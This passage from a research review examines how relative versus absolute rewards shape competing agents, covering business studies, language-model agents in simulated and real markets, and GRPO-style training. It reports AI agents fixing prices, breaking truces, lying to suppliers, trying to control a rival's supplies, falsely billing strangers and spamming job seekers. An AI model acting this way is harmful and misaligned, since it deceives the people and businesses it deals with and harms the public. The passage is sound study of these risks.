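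Armstrong and Collopy studied how such firms perform, using interviews that the economist Robert Lanzillotti had conducted at 20 large American companies, mostly between 1948 and 1951. They rated each company's pricing goals from 1 (profit only) to 11 (increasing market share only) and compared the ratings with return on investment, which is yearly profit as a percentage of assets. The correlation was −0.43 for 1947–1955 and stayed negative in each of the next three nine-year periods. All four companies that pursued only profit survived to 1994, while four of the six that pursued only share went bankrupt or were sold or broken up after poor results.

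These figures are weak evidence that the goals caused the results. The profit-seekers were DuPont, General Electric, Union Carbide and Alcoa, while the share-seekers included a grocer, a meat packer and a steelmaker, whose industries may have been less profitable. The correlation was strongest, at −0.54, for 1938–1946, before the interviews began. In that period, the four profit-seekers earned 3.3 percentage points more on their investments than the six share-seekers, and in 1947–1955 the gap was 3.2 points. Some of the goals were older than the interviews (the grocer, A&P, had announced its own by 1937), so they could have influenced the earlier results too, but a lasting difference in profitability between industries would also produce a similar gap in both periods.

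Armstrong and Green reviewed twelve newer studies and concluded that goals based on competitors harm profits. One study of 176 foreign ventures by 70 young technology firms found that those aiming to lead their industry had lower profits. Another found the opposite of what Armstrong and Green argue, but they point out that its questionnaire also counted sensible habits, such as discussing competitors' strategies.

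In a semester-long business game, 51 students ran 21 firms in four identical industries. In the industry whose managers were keenest to beat or harm competitors, the average firm ended the game worth $21.7 million, compared with $31.6 million to $33.8 million in the other three. With only four industries, this difference could be chance. Attitudes were also measured just two weeks before the end, so bad results could have made managers more hostile. The result does fit the earlier calculation that both firms in a market earn less when both pursue relative profit.

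### Does market share raise profit?

Defenders of market-share goals have long relied on the PIMS database (Profit Impact of Market Strategies), which holds figures on individual business units of large companies. Buzzell, Gale and Sultan reported in 1975 that businesses with 10 percentage points more market share had, on average, a return on investment about 5 points higher. Market share might plausibly raise returns because a large seller can spread its fixed costs, learn faster and bargain harder with suppliers, and customers may take its popularity as a sign of quality.

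The main objection is that a third factor may cause both high market share and high profit. A firm with an excellent product will tend to have many customers and high profits, even if neither causes the other. Jacobson and Aaker examined the same database in 1985 and concluded that much of the association came from such third factors, and that the direct effect of share was far smaller than earlier studies suggested. *Unobservable Effects and Business Performance* (1990) likewise found that PIMS studies exaggerated the effect of strategy by leaving out factors such as management skill, company culture and luck.

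Later researchers pooled the results of many studies. In *An Analysis of the Market Share-Profitability Relationship*, Szymanski, Bharadwaj and Varadarajan (1993) used 276 estimates and found a positive average effect of market share on profitability, but they warned that it might disappear once a study allowed for each firm's intangible strengths. In *When Does Market Share Matter*, Edeling and Himme (2018) used 863 estimates from 89 studies. On average, a 1% increase in a firm's share went with a 0.13% increase in its financial performance.

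This is much less than the PIMS figure. If a firm with a 20% return expands from 20% to 30% of its market, the PIMS estimate implies that its return would rise to about 25%, while Edeling and Himme's average implies about 21%. In a summary for managers, *Why Being #1 May Not Be the Best Path to Profitability*, they report that 18% of the estimates were negative, and that the corresponding averages for brands and customer relationships were 0.33% and 0.72%.

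The best recent evidence for the defenders comes from Bhattacharya, Morgan and Rego's *Examining Why and When Market Share Drives Firm Profit* (2022). They followed 244 American firms from 2000 to 2013 and compared each firm with itself in other years, which removes any advantage that stays constant over time. A 1% rise in share still predicted a rise of about 0.14% in the next year's profit. Most of the effect came through pricing power and perceived quality, and very little through efficiency. They also measured how much each firm focused on competitors in its annual reports and found that this didn't materially change the link between share and profit, which counts somewhat against Armstrong's view.

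But it matters how a firm gains market share. Bhattacharya and colleagues found that share was worth less to firms that had gained it by cutting prices, and that a higher share went with lower profit for firms serving a narrow niche. Share of revenue predicted profit, but share of units sold did not. So market share can be a fair sign of a successful business and still be a poor thing to reward. An agent trained to gain share has no reason to prefer improving its product to cutting prices at a loss, and cutting prices is usually easier.

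### Sabotage and the size of the prize

Sabotage, such as hiding information from a colleague or damaging their tools, helps only the saboteur, unlike a price cut. *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (Lazear, 1989) argues that when pay depends on comparisons between workers, employers should make it more equal than they otherwise would, because smaller differences reduce uncooperative behaviour.

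Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, turned this argument into an experiment. Three agents compete for one winner's prize, and the two losers receive a smaller one. Each agent chooses effort e, which raises its own output, and sabotage s, which lowers the output of both others. Agent i's output is

yᵢ = eᵢ + εᵢ − (the sum of the other two agents' sabotage),

where εᵢ is luck, equally likely to take any value between −60 and 60. Effort costs e²/70 and sabotage costs s²/20.

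In equilibrium, an extra unit of either one raises the agent's chance of winning by 1/120. Agents therefore increase each until its extra cost equals 1/120 of the gap between the prizes, Δ, which gives

e = 7Δ/24 and s = Δ/12.

With a gap of 120, each agent chooses 35 units of effort and 10 of sabotage. Each agent's sabotage reduces the output of both others, so the three produce 105 units and destroy 60. Halving the gap halves both numbers, so the agents still destroy 57% of what they produce. An employer who sees only the remaining output would conclude that the larger gap works better, since it leaves 45 units instead of 22.5.

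The result depends on the cost of sabotage. If that cost were halved to s²/40, each agent would choose 20 units of sabotage, and the three together would destroy 120 units of output, more than they produce. Widening the pay gap would then make matters worse, and equal pay would be best for the employer.

Harbring and Irlenbusch tested these predictions with 336 students. In the main version, a fourth player in each group acted as the employer and chose the prizes. Each group stayed together for 30 rounds and played for real money. Both effort and sabotage rose with the prize gap, as predicted. When the employer raised total pay without changing the gap, the agents worked harder but didn't reduce their sabotage, presumably because sabotaging less would have lowered their chances of winning.

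Two changes reduced sabotage without altering the incentives. In one, the instructions described the players as an employer and employees, and called the destructive choice "sabotage" instead of giving it a neutral label. In the other, all four players could exchange messages, and they often agreed on equal prizes and higher output. A relative reward alone therefore doesn't determine how much people harm their rivals, even when doing so is profitable.

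Evidence from outside the laboratory is scarce because saboteurs hide what they do. Harbring and Irlenbusch mention a survey in which workers reported that colleagues helped each other less where promotion incentives were strong. They also describe Garicano and Palacios-Huerta's study of a football rule change that increased the reward for winning. After the change, teams used more forwards and took more shots, but also used more defenders and collected more yellow cards. In another experiment they cite, participants could distort the assessment of each other's work, and the expectation of unfair treatment discouraged them from working.

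### Fruit pickers who held back

Relative pay had the opposite effect on a British fruit farm. Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2004), in *Relative and Absolute Incentives*, studied 142 seasonal pickers there in 2002. For the first 54 days, the farm calculated each worker's pay as

hourly pay = target wage × (own kilos per hour ÷ average kilos per hour in the field).

The farm had chosen this formula because it removes the effect of shared luck, such as bad weather or a poor field, on pay. If everyone works the same hours, the formula is a market-share reward multiplied by the number of workers. For the next 54 days, the farm paid a fixed rate per kilo, so pay depended on absolute output. The farm announced the change on the day it took effect and kept its other practices the same.

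Selfish workers would hardly have responded to the switch from relative pay to a fixed rate. Under relative pay, each worker's effort raises the average and so slightly lowers that worker's own pay, but in a field of 40 equal workers the model implies only about 1.3% less effort than under a fixed rate. The average worker actually picked at least 50% more per hour after the switch, with no loss of quality.

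Bandiera and colleagues argue that workers under relative pay held back to avoid reducing each other's earnings. If the workers had cared equally about everyone in the group, they would have picked as little as they could get away with, because doubling everyone's output leaves everyone's pay unchanged. They picked more than that, and their effort fitted a model in which the average worker weighted their own benefit about twice as heavily as the combined benefits of all their co-workers.

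Under relative pay, people picked even less when more of their friends were in the same field, especially in small groups. Under the fixed rate, relationships between co-workers made no difference to productivity in this sample. However, a later study by the same team, *Social Incentives in the Workplace* (2009), found that workers on absolute pay picked more alongside friends who were more able than they were, and less alongside friends who were less able. Friends can therefore influence effort for reasons unrelated to relative pay.

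In *Social preferences and the response to incentives*, a revised version of the fruit-picker study, Rasul, Barankay and Bandiera (2005) report that workers held back only when they could watch each other. This looks more like collusion than kindness alone, because someone who simply cared about colleagues would hold back whether or not anyone was looking. In collusion, each worker goes slowly as long as the others do.

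This evidence comes from one farm and one change of pay, although the researchers could compare the same workers before and after. It still shows that a relative reward doesn't always make people more aggressive. The students who exchanged messages in Harbring and Irlenbusch's experiment also cooperated, but the employer joined their agreement and gained from it, whereas the pickers cooperated at the farm's expense.

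### Copies of one model

The pickers' pay was close to zero-sum, but they could all gain if everyone worked less hard, because picking fruit is tiring. A trained agent has no such reason to hold back if its reward counts only its share. It does if the reward also subtracts something that every agent could reduce by competing less, such as advertising spending or computing time.

Copies of one model might find this kind of restraint easier than strangers do. Suppose three copies enter Harbring and Irlenbusch's tournament, and each expects the others to make the same choice as it does. Each then has a one-in-three chance of winning whatever they all choose, so effort and sabotage would only lower its payoff. The copies would choose neither, and the designer would avoid the sabotage but also lose the output that effort produces.

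An agent would reason like this only if it knew it was facing copies and treated their choices as tied to its own. Ordinary training discourages this, because a copy that tries slightly harder than the others earns more in that round, and training reinforces what it did. Restraint is more likely to survive if the same agents meet repeatedly and can react to each other, as the pricing algorithms did when they kept the same partners. The pickers also met this condition, since they lived together on the farm and could see each other work. We can't predict from their behaviour what copies of a model will do, but it is a good reason to test copies together as well as against unfamiliar agents.

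### Executive pay and competition

When companies set their chief executives' pay, they risk encouraging both costly aggression and collusion. If their only aim were to remove the effect of luck shared with rivals, an executive's pay should fall when rivals do well. Aggarwal and Samwick reported in 1999 that among large American companies it tended to rise instead, and that rivals' results counted for more in more competitive industries. They argued that shareholders use pay to soften competition, because an executive who benefits from a rival's profit has less reason to start a price war. The price-setting example in the previous section leads to the same recommendation, since the owner there did best with a β of about −0.26.

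Another explanation is that boards fail to remove shared luck from pay, but it is less clear why they would fail more often in competitive industries.

Bloomfield, Marvão and Spagnolo (2023) tested whether companies avoid relative pay because they fear it will cause costly aggression. Firms that had belonged to illegal cartels were more likely to tie their chief executive's pay to performance against other companies while the cartel was operating, and they often stopped soon after the authorities broke up the cartel. A plausible reason is that cartel members have already agreed not to undercut each other, so relative pay can filter out luck that affects them all without setting off a price war. The timing isn't conclusive, because firms may change many other things after a prosecution, including their executives. But if the explanation is right, agents that behave peacefully under a relative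 reward may do so because they are colluding.

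## How language-model agents behave when they share a market

Unlike pricing algorithms, language-model agents can write to their competitors, so they can bargain, bluff and make explicit agreements. In most published experiments, researchers score each agent on how much money it makes. In a few, they tell or train the agents to beat an opponent. Only one of the experiments described below trains its models on the score. In the others, researchers at most tell the models how they will be scored, and the models' behaviour also reflects their earlier training.

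### Several vending machines on one street

Andon Labs made Vending-Bench Arena by adding competitors to its vending-machine simulation. Each agent runs its own machine, and all the machines are at one location. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) describe the rules in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*. Usually four agents compete for one pool of customers over a simulated year. Each starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee, and an agent that misses the fee ten days in a row goes out of business. Agents set their own prices and find their own suppliers. They can see each other's prices and stock, and can send each other private emails, money and goods.

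Each agent is scored on its own profit, but because the agents share customers, an agent can sell more when the machine next to it is empty or has high prices. Sharing customers also seems to lower profits. Li and colleagues compared twelve models in both versions of the simulation. The models made an average profit of $1,447 in the arena, where they shared customers, and $3,076 when they ran the only machine.

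The instructions tell agents to run a profitable business. They contain nothing for or against lying or collusion.

### One email in eight

Li and colleagues examined 2,583 emails between agents, from 20 runs with 13 models. They called an email misaligned if it contained a threat, manipulation, a false statement of fact, or a proposal to fix retail prices or divide up customers. Price cuts and offers to pool orders to reach a supplier's minimum did not count. A language model sorted the emails, and a program then compared their factual claims with the simulator's records.

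By this method, 12.6% of the emails were misaligned, including some in every run. About 65% of the misaligned emails were false statements and about 21% were collusion. When Li and colleagues repeated the process with two other language models, the figures were 11.5% and 10.4%, and only 7.4% of emails were classified as misaligned by all three.

Many of the false statements may be mistakes. Li and colleagues had a model read summaries of the agents' reasoning, and it found no stated intention to deceive behind any of the 131 false-statement emails that came with a summary. However, the summaries leave out part of the reasoning, and the model did find knowing misrepresentation in the summaries for 69 emails that had passed the other checks. Most of the false statements concerned a past payment or delivery. The agents could have checked all 137 false claims about payments in their bank records,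 and in 73% of these cases the agent had looked at the records within the previous day. If the false statements aren't counted, the misaligned fraction falls to 4.4%.

Agents kept 57% of the promises to send money or goods that they made in misaligned emails, but only 32% of those in neutral emails. This is evidence against simple confusion, because an agent that had lost track of its business would be unlikely to keep more of the promises it made in misaligned emails. However, those emails contained only 58 such promises.

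An email was more likely to be misaligned when its sender was short of stock (odds ratio 1.58) or had recently received a misaligned email from the recipient (odds ratio 1.65). Either condition would raise a 10% chance of misalignment to about 15%. The link with a recent misaligned email held up in every check, but the link with low stock weakened when other models sorted the emails.

In an exploratory breakdown, agents that were short of stock used more manipulation but did not make more false statements. An agent with an empty machine has the most to gain from pressing a competitor for supplies, so an ordinary profit motive could explain this.

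The odds that an email was misaligned fell by about a tenth every 30 days, or about three-quarters over the year. Li and colleagues had expected a rise, partly because people who play a repeated game tend to break agreements as the end approaches. They couldn't tell whether the odds fell because the agents had settled into routines or because they had become less engaged with each other.

The models that made the most money when running alone were about as likely as the others to send misaligned emails, and stronger models did not single out weaker ones. With only twelve models, the study could have missed a moderate relationship between performance and misalignment. Misalignment rates ranged from 3.5% to 38.1%, and varied more between versions of one company's models than between company averages. All the models were scored by the same rule, so these differences must come from the models,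 the rivals they met or chance.

### Truces and a captive customer

Andon Labs has published its own reports on individual models, with extracts from their emails and reasoning. These reports are less systematic than the email study, but they show more of what the agents were trying to do.

In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into its wholesale customer. In its reasoning, the model mentioned both the money it would make on these sales and a "dependent relationship" in which it would control the competitor's supplies. It planned to use this control to dictate the competitor's prices.

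Such a plan can also benefit a firm rewarded for absolute profit. In the two-firm market used earlier to compare prices and output, each firm made 30 units at a cost of 10 each and earned 900. Suppose the second firm has to buy its units from the first for 25 each. Its best output falls to 20, the first firm's rises to 35, and the price rises from 40 to 45. The first firm then earns 1,225 from its own customers and 300 from supplying its rival, while the rival's profit falls to 400. The first firm gains 625 even though it is not rewarded for the rival's loss. The plan fails if the rival can find a cheaper supplier.

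Fable 5 was also the only model to initiate price collusion when it competed against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.8 still took part in cartels, but it did so less than earlier Claude models and made less money.

In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 competed against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The Japanese site TechFeed reports final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus and $3,200 for Kimi. In one episode, described by TechCrunch and quoted in Reece (2026), all three agents were paying $1.50 for a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14.

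Absolute profit can explain both the proposal and the betrayal. Suppose 90 people a day buy from the cheapest machine and split evenly when prices are equal. At $2.15, each agent earns $19.50 a day. By charging $2.14, Sol can earn $57.60 a day until the others respond. If they match its price, all three earn $19.20 a day, only 30 cents less than before.

A Ukrainian retelling of the TechCrunch story, Сизов (2026), *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, reports that Opus's water sales then fell to zero overnight. Opus accused Sol of manipulation but declined to report Sol because, it said, Sol had competed and not committed fraud. When Opus matched the $2.14 price, Sol complained to the simulated management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus. The management gave every complaint the same noncommittal reply and never intervened, so the only deterrent to breaking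 an agreement was how rivals might react.

Opus 5 later broke more agreements than its competitors did. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it broke 11 truces across all runs, while GPT broke two and Kimi broke one. Opus recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, a US law against cartels, but later proposed price floors and a division of products.

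The agents in these games were scored on absolute profit, but their goal may have been partly to outperform each other. The Ukrainian account describes the task as earning more money than the other models, which would make rank the goal. Andon Labs and Li and colleagues, who are better placed to know, both describe individual scoring. Still, the agents knew that they were competing with other models, and Andon Labs publishes a leaderboard. A model that has learned to guess what its scorer wants, like the late version of o3 that Højmark and colleagues tested, might try to finish first without being told to.

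### Deception without a rival

In September 2026, Andon Labs tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7. Each model ran a vending machine alone six times, and then all three competed in four arena games. *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that none of them colluded. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it, whereas Opus 5 had proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its arena games. Both Opus models were scored on the same kind of measure, so the difference probably comes from how Anthropic trained them, although they also faced different opponents.

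All three models deceived suppliers. In one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that these were its previous distributor's prices. In another, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and that supplier matched the false price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had not charged it for, and Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its context or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up, which is a stricter test than the one in the email study.

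Opus 5.5 made both of its false price claims in runs where it had no competitor. Cheaper stock raises profit whether or not anyone else is selling, so a score based on absolute profit can reward this kind of lie in either case. Deception in the arena is therefore poor evidence that competition made the agents dishonest.

A model did not have to lie to do well. GPT-6 Astra holds the highest balance for a machine run alone, at $15,515, and Andon Labs reports that the model never lied. GPT-6 Sol came second with $14,428.

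Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes worse conduct outside a simulation. Seven models ran for 72 hours. Each received $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. Qwen 3.8 billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and sent them spam. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices at once, and none of the models earned anything. The instructions didn't mention beating anyone, and the victims were members of the public.

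### The winner that sold nothing

In December 2026, Andon Labs put three models in charge of five real businesses each for its *Make Me a Million-Bench*. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) gives the rules and most of the results. Each business started with $1,000. The models chose what to sell, built websites and looked for real customers. Andon Labs ranked the models by average profit, and all 15 businesses lost money.

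| Model | Sales | Revenue | Fraction of all revenue | Average profit per business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | 0% | −$89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | 85% | −$203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | 15% | −$256 |

Astra won without selling anything. It spent only $65 per business on advertising, and it applied a 24-hour delivery rule so literally that it turned away paying customers. If Andon Labs had ranked the models by revenue or market share, Fable would have come first and Astra last. All three did worse than they would have by leaving the money in the bank.

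Of the 15 businesses, Fable's Same Day Funeral Programs had the highest revenue, $338, but also the biggest loss, $503. Astra's Exhibit Volume sold nothing and had the smallest loss, $18. A designer who selected businesses by either revenue or profit would therefore copy a poor example of how to run one.

Andon Labs concluded that Astra won by calculating that inactivity was the most profitable strategy. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Andon Labs said this calculation rested more on pessimism than on data. A profit score doesn't distinguish a sound decision to stay out of a bad market from a failure to try, because both end near zero. A designer who wants agents to look for profitable sales would need a market where they can find some.

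With only five businesses per model, one result can shift a model's average a lot. Without the funeral business, Fable's average loss would have been $128, about two-thirds of the way to closing its gap with Astra. Three days also gives agents little time to improve their advertising or win repeat customers, so a longer test might favour a model that can sell.

The published profits also leave out the cost of running the models. In Bottleneck Labs' experiment, that cost accounted for about $2,800 of the nearly $3,200 the agents lost. Anyone who rewards absolute profit has to decide whether to count an agent's computing time as a cost.

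### Training on the preferred message

In the experiment described in the first section, El and Zou did train models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that would beat a competing message. Language models played the twenty audience members, each with a different personality, and the message that most of them preferred became a training example. In a second version, the model being trained also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message.

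The table shows results for the version that included the audience's thoughts. A win rate of 50% would mean training made no difference to success.

| Model and task | Win rate against the untrained model | Fault | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
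| Llama, elections | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Populist language also rose from 26.7% to 29.9% of Qwen's campaign messages and from 23.0% to 25.0% of Llama's. In social media posts, encouragement of unsafe behaviour rose from 1.6% to 1.9% for Qwen and from 1.0% to 1.4% for Llama.

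Training added about three misleading sales pitches per thousand for Llama. The largest rise in disinformation was in Qwen's social media posts, at about 31 per thousand.

Success and dishonesty did not always increase together. After either version of the training, Llama's social media posts won more often but contained less disinformation. With the simpler version, Qwen's sales pitches won barely more than half the time, yet their rate of misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43%. El and Zou nevertheless found that larger gains in success usually went with larger increases in misconduct.

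The models had no way to harm a competitor during training, because both pitches came from the same model and one could beat the other only by persuading more customers. An absolute score might have had much the same effect. If each customer had rated how likely they were to buy, keeping the pitch with the higher average rating would often have selected the same examples. Neither method would have reliably penalised a convincing false claim, because the customers judged only the messages.

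### Telling models that only one can win

In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) changed only the stakes of a debate between four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4). The models worked on a question over several rounds, and each could read the others' earlier proposals. In the ordinary debate, they just discussed the question. In the contest, their instructions called the discussion a zero-sum game with one winner and warned that the loser would get nothing and be removed from the platform.

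Another language model then scored the answers for boasting, alarmist language, attacks on other agents and flattery. The table gives the combined score, and higher numbers mean more of this behaviour. The last column gives the scores when a judge that took no part in the contest gave all the agents objective comments on their proposals after each round.

| Task | Ordinary debate | Contest | Contest with a fair judge |
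|---|---|---|---|
| Search questions with a known answer | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Open research questions | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Persuasive essays | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

Boasting increased most, followed by alarmist language and then attacks on other agents. Accuracy on the search questions also fell, from 24% to 20%. Factual accuracy, scored out of 1, fell from 0.28 to 0.10 on the research questions and from 0.50 to 0.26 on the essays. The judge's comments partly restored factual accuracy, but accuracy on the search questions fell further, to 10%. Ma and colleagues suggest that the comments discouraged the speculative guesses that hard searches sometimes need.

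In groups of ten models, the contest produced somewhat lower scores for competitive behaviour on all three tasks. This fits the argument that comparison matters less among many competitors, but the larger groups also included six other models, which may have been less competitive to begin with.

The same four models took part in both conditions, so this is good evidence that changing the stated stakes can change how models treat each other. It doesn't isolate the effect of a relative score, because the instructions introduced a single winner and a threat of removal at the same time, and the threat alone might make a model write more aggressively. The agents also had nothing to acquire except the evaluator's approval, so their boasts and insults are little evidence of whether they would buy up a rival's supplies.

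### Giving up points to stay ahead

The students in Armstrong and Collopy's pricing experiment often gave up imaginary profit to hurt a competitor. In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) looked for the same tendency in eight language models. Each model chose one of four options that gave points to itself and to another model. The researchers told it whether it was ahead or behind and whether the margin was small or large, then let it revise its choice. They then showed it what the other model had supposedly chosen and let it revise its choice again.

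The table shows one set of options. The last column, calculated from the points, shows how much a model would have to value each point its peer loses, in points of its own, for that option to be the best.

| Option | Own points | Peer's points | Lead | Value of a peer's lost point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | −2 | below 0.17 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.17 to 0.67 |
| C | 2 | −2 | 4 | 0.67 to 0.75 |
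| D | −1 | −6 | 5 | above 0.75 |

A model that cares only about its own points should take A. One that wants to come first, and otherwise to have as many points as possible, should take B. Only a model that values the peer's points nearly as much as its own would accept a loss and choose D.

Ramamoorthy and colleagues found that some models gave up points to reduce the other player's advantage, while others took as many points as they could. When asked directly, most denied any such rivalry, but several chose differently when the researchers introduced competition or uneven credit. Observing a model's choices is therefore a better way to learn its attitude to competitors than asking it.

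These results are hard to apply to a market. The points couldn't be exchanged for anything, and the peer's choice was hypothetical, so no other agent could retaliate. The paper is also unclear about which options forced a trade-off between points and lead. In the set shown in the table, the model's lead grows as its own points fall, but the paper describes this set as one where more points also bring a bigger lead. This makes it harder to tell rivalry from an ordinary preference for more points.

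### The missing comparison

None of these studies trains the same agents on absolute and on relative reward in one market where they can affect each other, so none can show how much of this behaviour comes from the reward.

| Study | What the agents pursued | Trained on it? | Could they harm a rival? | Did the researchers vary the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench Arena | Own profit | No | Yes | No |
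| Make Me a Million-Bench | Own profit | No | Hardly | No |
| Moloch's Bargain | Winning a comparison of two messages | Yes | No | No |
| Hunger Game Debate | Being the only winner | No | Only by argument | Yes, together with a threat |
| neuralFOMO | Points | No | Yes, on paper | No, but they showed the standings |

The clearest examples of cartels, broken truces and attempts to control a rival's supplies come from the arena, where each agent is scored on its own profit. It is therefore too early to blame relative scoring for this behaviour. Relative scoring might still make it more common, because a rival's loss would then raise an agent's reward even if the agent's own profit stayed the same.

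Andon Labs may already have some useful data, because it has also run arena games in which teams of agents compete. Li and colleagues left these games for later work. Team games change which agents are rivals within the same simulation, so comparing agents' emails in team and individual games could give an early indication of how much the goal matters. This would apply only to models that are told the goal, not to models trained on it.

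## Choosing and testing a reward for agents trained together

Anyone training agents for a shared market should first check the training method for hidden comparisons, then choose the reward, and then test the trained agents. Published results support the mathematics of the first step and some of the tests. The advice on weights and most of the predictions are inferences from the models and experiments in the earlier sections. No published trial seems to have tested the whole procedure.

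### Find the comparisons already in the training method

A designer can write down absolute profit as the reward and still train agents to beat each other, because many training methods compare scores before using them. The most common comparison is harmless. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular way to train language models to reason, has a model attempt one task several times. It then gives each attempt an advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces it:

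advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

*CoRPO* (2025) describes this as comparing an attempt with the other sampled attempts instead of with absolute correctness. An attempt that loses $10 has a positive advantage if the others lose $50. But each attempt runs in its own copy of the task, so it can't take customers or supplies from the others.

Subtracting the average doesn't change what the agent learns to pursue. An action's probability can rise only if the probabilities of other actions fall, so adding the same amount to every action's score has no effect on average. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the general rule for any baseline b that the action can't affect:

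E[(R − b) ∇log π] = ∇E[R].

Here R is the reward, π is the probability of the chosen action, and ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the model.

An attempt does affect the group's average, because the average includes that attempt's reward, but this changes only the size of the update. With eight attempts, the gap between an attempt's reward and the average of all eight is exactly seven-eighths of the gap to the average of the other seven, so a slightly higher learning rate makes up the difference. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, derives the same result.

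The same subtraction has a different effect when the four agents share one market, because each agent can lower the average by making a rival lose money. As with any reward measured against the group's average, a rival's loss of one dollar then raises an agent's reward as much as 33 cents of its own profit would. A designer who runs four copies of a model in one market and lets the GRPO code treat their profits as a group therefore introduces a relative reward without changing the reward function. Comparing each agent with agents in the same position in separate runs of the market avoids this.

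### Dividing by the spread

GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the objective. Bay and Yearick show that, with binary rewards, it puts extra weight on tasks that the model almost always passes or almost always fails. In a set of 215,608 mathematics problems, such tasks supplied 24.7% of the training signal with the division and 13.9% without it.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, warns that dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the most weight to groups that are almost unanimous. This is true of single attempts but not of whole groups. One success among eight attempts has an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1 for each success in an even split. But by Bay and Yearick's formula, the update from the whole group has a weight of 0.33, against 0.50 for the even split. Without the division, the weights would be 0.11 and 0.25.

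*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) describes a further distortion from ignoring groups where every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. If a model solves a task 10% of the time, the remaining groups of eight have an average success rate of about 18%. GRPO compares a success with that higher rate and so undervalues it.

Neither distortion rewards harm to a rival, but when the reward is money, dividing by the spread can teach an agent to take bad bets. Suppose four of eight attempts stay out of a market and earn nothing. The other four each take a bet with a 90% chance of gaining $1 and a 10% chance of losing $100, which loses $9.10 on average. About two-thirds of the time all four bets win, and each has an advantage of +1. When one bet loses, its advantage is −2.65. A $1,000 loss would give almost the same advantage, because a bigger loss also widens the spread. Averaged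 over all possible results, the bet has an advantage of +0.52, so training makes it more common. Without the division, the average is −4.55, and the agent learns to stay out.

The division also discourages some very profitable bets, such as one that usually loses $1 but has a 10% chance of gaining $100. A designer can leave the division out, or divide instead by the spread across a large batch of different tasks. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) describes the second approach as the usual practice in reinforcement learning.

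### Copying winners and playing against copies

Population-based training runs several agents in parallel and periodically replaces weak ones with altered copies of strong ones. Even if each agent's reward is absolute profit, its survival depends on how that profit ranks against the others'. When the agents share a market, this favours those that hold their rivals back, since an agent that maximises relative profit can earn more than one that maximises its own profit.

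Putting each agent in a separate market removes that advantage, but selection can still favour luck. If a designer has twenty equally good agents and copies only the top scorer, an agent whose results vary twice as much as the others' comes first about 19% of the time, instead of 5%. If the designer instead replaces the bottom fifth with copies of the top fifth, a wider spread raises an average agent's chances of being copied and of being replaced equally, so it gains nothing. Averaging several test runs before copying any agent also reduces the effect of luck.

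Zero-sum self-play, in which a model plays against copies of itself, is the method that most explicitly rewards relative performance. SPIRAL, a 2025 project, used it to improve a language model's reasoning through simple games. It kept a separate baseline for each role so that the advantage of moving first was not mistaken for skill. These baselines reduce noise but do not remove the rivalry, which comes from the game's scoring. One of SPIRAL's games is a negotiation between players who value the goods differently, so a trade can benefit both even though only one can win. The project measured gains in reasoning, but it remains an open question whether such training also teaches a model to treat trading partners as opponents.

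| Training method | Does an agent gain from a rival's loss? | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Separate attempts, average subtracted | No | Less noise |
| Separate attempts, also divided by the group's spread | No | Distorted response to rare gains and losses |
| n agents in one market, average subtracted | Yes, 1/(n − 1) dollars per dollar | Less noise if they share luck |
| Copying top earners from separate markets | No | Can favour luck |
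| Copying top earners from one market | Yes | Can favour luck |
| Zero-sum self-play | Yes, in full | Average reward never rises |
| Training on all agents' average profit | No, it loses | Encourages joint pricing |

Comparisons can also enter training through the memory of past rounds, as in Han's experiments with replay. The published description of a training run may not make clear which objective drives the updates. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing*, for example, gives conflicting objectives, and only the code would show which one was used.

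### Choose the reference and its weight

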